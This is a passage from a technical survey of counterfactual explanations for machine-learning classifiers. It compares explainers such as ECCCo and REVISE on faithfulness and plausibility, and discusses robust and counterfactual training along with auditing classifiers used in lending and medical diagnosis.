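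Some explainers hide defects by design. The method in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* holds features fixed if they are merely correlated with the label, though the paper acknowledges that the classifier may use them. In its traffic sign example, the method favours changing what is written on the sign over changing the sign's shape. If a classifier recognised stop signs by shape alone, an engineer would need to know, but this explainer is designed to avoid showing it.

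Requiring counterfactuals to be realistic does not exclude adversarial examples either. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) point out that a classifier can have small local quirks even among realistic pictures, and a search for the smallest realistic change may exploit them. They therefore train a smoother copy of the classifier to guide the search, which stops only when the original classifier changes its answer. They also argue that it matters more for a counterfactual to reveal what the classifier uses than to look good.

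Generators can still expose the defects they can draw. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) examines a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars on railways. Its program changes one visual concept at a time, draws the result and counts how often the real classifier changes its answer. Changing the railway tracks changed the answer in 40 verified cases, although tracks should not matter. The pictures also made it possible to correct the concept's automatic name, because they showed that the shortcut was a central view down a receding track rather than rails as such. Further training against this shortcut raised accuracy, averaged over pictures with and without it, from 96.4% to 97.2%, which removed about a fifth of the remaining errors.

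*GRAIL* (2026), which explains time-series classifiers, warns that a more powerful generator can raise measured faithfulness while making the measurement less meaningful. Its own generator was badly calibrated on the data where its explanations scored as most faithful.

### Measuring plausibility and faithfulness separately

*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) starts with a picture of a 9 and three explainers that each alter it so that a classifier labels it a 7. One result is almost indistinguishable from the original, one looks like an adversarial example, and one looks like a real 7. The classifier gives all three a very high probability of being a 7, so its output cannot show which result best explains the classifier.

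They therefore use two measures with the same form,

(1/n) Σᵢ dist(x′, xᵢ),

the average distance between the counterfactual x′ and n other inputs. For implausibility, these inputs are real training examples of the target class. For unfaithfulness, a program generates them from the classifier itself. It starts with random values and moves step by step towards inputs to which the classifier gives a high score for the class, adding some noise each time. "Faithful" thus has a narrower meaning than in earlier sections. It means that the counterfactual resembles what the classifier has learned to treat as typical of the class.

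Their explainer, ECCCo, adds two penalties to the usual search, one for a low class score and one for uncertainty about the class. They compared it with Wachter and colleagues' search and REVISE, an older explainer that searches through a generator's codes. The table shows results on Californian house prices; lower numbers are better. The joint energy models were trained both to classify inputs and to generate realistic ones.

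| Explainer | Ordinary networks: unfaithfulness | Ordinary networks: implausibility | Joint energy models: unfaithfulness | Joint energy models: implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter's search | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

For ordinary networks, the most faithful explainer also gave by far the least plausible explanations. For joint energy models, ECCCo and REVISE were almost equally faithful and plausible. REVISE's explanations were equally plausible for both types of classifier, as we would expect if their plausibility came from its generator. ECCCo's explanations were plausible only when the classifier had learned what real examples look like, so ECCCo is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust a classifier.

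The faithfulness measure is less reliable than the plausibility measure. The explainers' faithfulness scores differ little, and for a simple network classifying digits, they all fell between 0.243 and 0.248. ECCCo also has an advantage on this measure because it optimizes for high class scores, and the program uses those same scores to generate the comparison inputs.

A deeper problem is that a classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between its scores. Scores of 2 for approval and 1 for refusal make approval 73% likely, and so do scores of 12 and 11. Adding 10 to both scores for only some applicants would therefore not change anyone's probabilities. But the program would generate different inputs from the altered classifier, and different counterfactuals would count as faithful.

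### Why robust classifiers give more meaningful answers

The other option is to change the classifier. In adversarial training, developers alter inputs during training to increase the classifier's error, and teach it to give the original labels anyway. By 2019, researchers had noticed that image classifiers trained this way respond most to changes that people can recognise. One reason is that if no faint change can flip the answer, the smallest change that does flip it must be larger, and so is more likely to be visible.

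*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) explains why the change also tends to look like something recognisable. Realistic pictures occupy a small part of the space of all pictures. Suppose a classifier's score rises by 3 for each step that keeps a picture realistic and by 4 for each step that makes it unrealistic. Training that penalises sensitivity adds a penalty proportional to 3² + 4² = 25. The classifier needs the slope of 3 to tell realistic pictures apart, but it can drop the slope of 4 without changing its output on any of them, which reduces the 25 to 9.

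This training also moves the closest counterfactual. Before training, the shortest step that gained five points combined 0.6 in the realistic direction with 0.8 in the unrealistic one. After training, it is about 1.7 in the realistic direction alone. Srinivas and colleagues prove that, for very small changes, being insensitive to unrealistic directions is equivalent to having gradients that point in realistic ones. They do not prove that robust training always produces this insensitivity, but they found it with several training methods on CIFAR-10.

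They also found that classifiers can be too robust. With a little robust training, the classifiers were accurate but their gradients looked like noise. With a moderate amount, the gradients came closest to those of a modern image generator, which they used as a stand-in for the ideal. With too much, the classifiers also became insensitive to realistic changes, and accuracy fell steeply. This is consistent with Tramèr and colleagues' experiments on digits, in which the output of robust networks stayed the same after the true label had changed.

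Even the best robust classifiers lose some accuracy. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust classifiers published between 2018 and 2024 with ordinary ones. Where the accuracy of an ordinary classifier with the same network design was known, the average loss was 8.5 percentage points on ImageNet and, for robustness to changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier correctly classified 93.6% of ordinary pictures and 75.3% of attacked ones, while the best ordinary classifier reached 99.5% on ordinary pictures. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still cites the loss of predictive but fragile features as one explanation for the lower accuracy.

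Pushing counterfactuals further from the original examples is not enough to remove the conflict. Giorgi, Silvestri and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability through Explainability*, argue that overfitted classifiers have unusually close counterfactuals, and add a training penalty that keeps each example at a distance from its counterfactual. They want better predictions on new data and explicitly do not consider plausibility, so their counterfactuals could be distant and still meaningless.

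### Counterfactual training step by step

*Counterfactual Training* (2026) combines adversarial training with a direct penalty for unrealistic counterfactuals. In each round, the program does the following:

1. It draws some training inputs, picks a random target class for each, and draws a real example x⁺ of that class.
2. It searches for a counterfactual x′ of each input. The counterfactual is finished when the classifier gives the target class a high enough probability.
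3. It keeps an unfinished, only slightly altered version from the same search, x′ₐ, as an adversarial example.
4. It adjusts the classifier's weights to reduce

   ℓ(x, y) + λ₁[E(x⁺) − E(x′)] + λ₂ ℓ(x′ₐ, y) + λ₃[E(x⁺)² + E(x′)²].

Here ℓ is the usual training loss, E is the negative of the classifier's score for the target class, and each λ weights a term. The first term is ordinary training. The second raises the score of the real example and lowers that of the counterfactual. If a real approved borrower scores 2 and the counterfactual 5, the bracket equals −2 + 5 = 3, and training reduces it. Later searches then have to find different counterfactuals, and the two effects balance once counterfactuals resemble real examples. The third term is adversarial training on x′ₐ, and the last stops the scores from growing without limit.

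The program never uses the true label of x′. It lowers the score of a finished counterfactual even if the person described would repay. The labels enter through x⁺, so the method trains the classifier on what recorded members of a class look like, not on whether each new input belongs to that class.

Altmeyer and colleagues compared networks trained with the method against the same kind of network with ordinary training, using four artificial datasets, four real tabular datasets and handwritten digits. They report that implausibility fell by up to 90%, but that figure comes from an artificial dataset of points arranged in circles. The table shows the results on real data. The first measure is the average distance from the counterfactuals to real examples, the second compares the counterfactuals as a group with real examples as a group, and the last column gives the share of searches that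 reached the target class.

| Dataset | Fall in average distance | Fall in group difference | Searches that succeeded, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes (Adult) | 0% | 34% | 99%, 68% |
| Californian housing | 11% | 63% | 100%, 100% |
| Credit-card default | 10% | 50% | 100%, 72% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 11% | 25% | 100%, 94% |
| Handwritten digits | 6% | unclear | 100%, 100% |

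The gains are real but moderate, and the last column casts doubt on some of them. Altmeyer and colleagues measured plausibility only for successful searches. For census incomes and credit-card default, about three in ten searches failed after the new training, and those searches might have produced the least plausible counterfactuals. The researchers argue that longer searches would succeed more often, and that even a valid counterfactual may be too demanding to act on.

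The improvement in robustness is clearer. Under attack, some ordinary networks lost almost all their accuracy, while the retrained networks kept much of theirs. Accuracy on unaltered data stayed about the same except on Give Me Some Credit, where it fell substantially. Training with only the realism penalty or only the adversarial examples also helped, and on the two credit datasets the full method did not improve plausibility more than either part alone.

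Of the explainers used during training, ECCCo gave the best results, while REVISE gave smaller gains and was more likely to reduce plausibility. This supports the objection to generators, because counterfactuals that a generator has already made realistic contain less information about what the classifier needs to unlearn.

A lender can also tell the program to protect features that people cannot change, such as age. The program then ignores differences in age when it penalises unrealistic counterfactuals, which should make the classifier rely more on other features. Protecting features made the changes applicants needed 66% smaller on the Give Me Some Credit data but 18% larger on the credit-card default data. Altmeyer and colleagues warn that other features may be proxies for age, and that a lender could misuse the method to favour features that some groups find harder to change.

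### Whether the two kinds of explanation converge

The results for joint energy models and counterfactual training suggest that faithful explanations become more realistic as a classifier improves, but only if it learns more about what the members of each class look like. A higher test score is not enough, since a classifier can separate two classes very accurately without learning this. If it has learned exactly what the members look like, the two definitions in the 2023 paper coincide, so the same explanation can satisfy both.

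Even then, a realistic counterfactual can be wrong about repayment or useless as advice, and it tends to be further from the applicant's actual data. Retraining the classifier might remove the approval at €29,000, and the applicant would then truthfully learn that she needs €10,000 more. The explanation would be better supported, but she would be worse off if people on €29,000 do repay.

### When nobody can retrain the classifier

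A hospital that buys a finished diagnostic program usually cannot retrain it. Some explainers instead use a second, robust classifier to make their changes to the input meaningful, but the meaning may then come from the second classifier. Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, avoid this by using the original classifier's gradient, limited to the regions that matter most to its decision. Their method still needs a generator to make the result realistic.

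Kelly and colleagues change a classifier's answer without using a generator. For a brain scan that the classifier has labelled healthy, their program finds the most similar scan labelled as showing a tumour, and identifies a minimal set of pixels in it that is enough for the classifier to answer "tumour". It then moves the values in a small patch of the first scan towards the values of those pixels until the classifier changes its answer. They tested this on 560 brain scans and 277 pictures of skin, using classifiers that others had trained, and the altered images stayed closer to the originals than images made by generators did.

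The altered patch need not look like a tumour. Kelly and colleagues consider this an advantage for auditing, since a classifier that labels a harmless smudge as disease has a fault the hospital should know about. The program can smooth the patch after the classifier's answer has changed, so a careful user would rerun the classifier on the final picture.

If only a lack of time or money rules out full retraining, a more limited change may still be possible. Altmeyer and colleagues found that counterfactual training also helped when they used it only for the second half of training, which suggests that a lender could apply it to an existing classifier. The repair of the railway classifier also left the large underlying network unchanged.

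Otherwise, the owner can run two searches for each case, one for the closest counterfactual of any kind and one restricted to realistic inputs or recorded cases. For the applicant on €26,000, the first would return €29,000 and the second €38,000. A single gap like this may mean little, because recorded cases can be sparse. If the gaps are wide for many applicants in well-populated parts of the data, the classifier probably has a fault that using only the realistic search would hide. The lender should then have loan officers review refusals in those parts of the data until it can replace the classifier.
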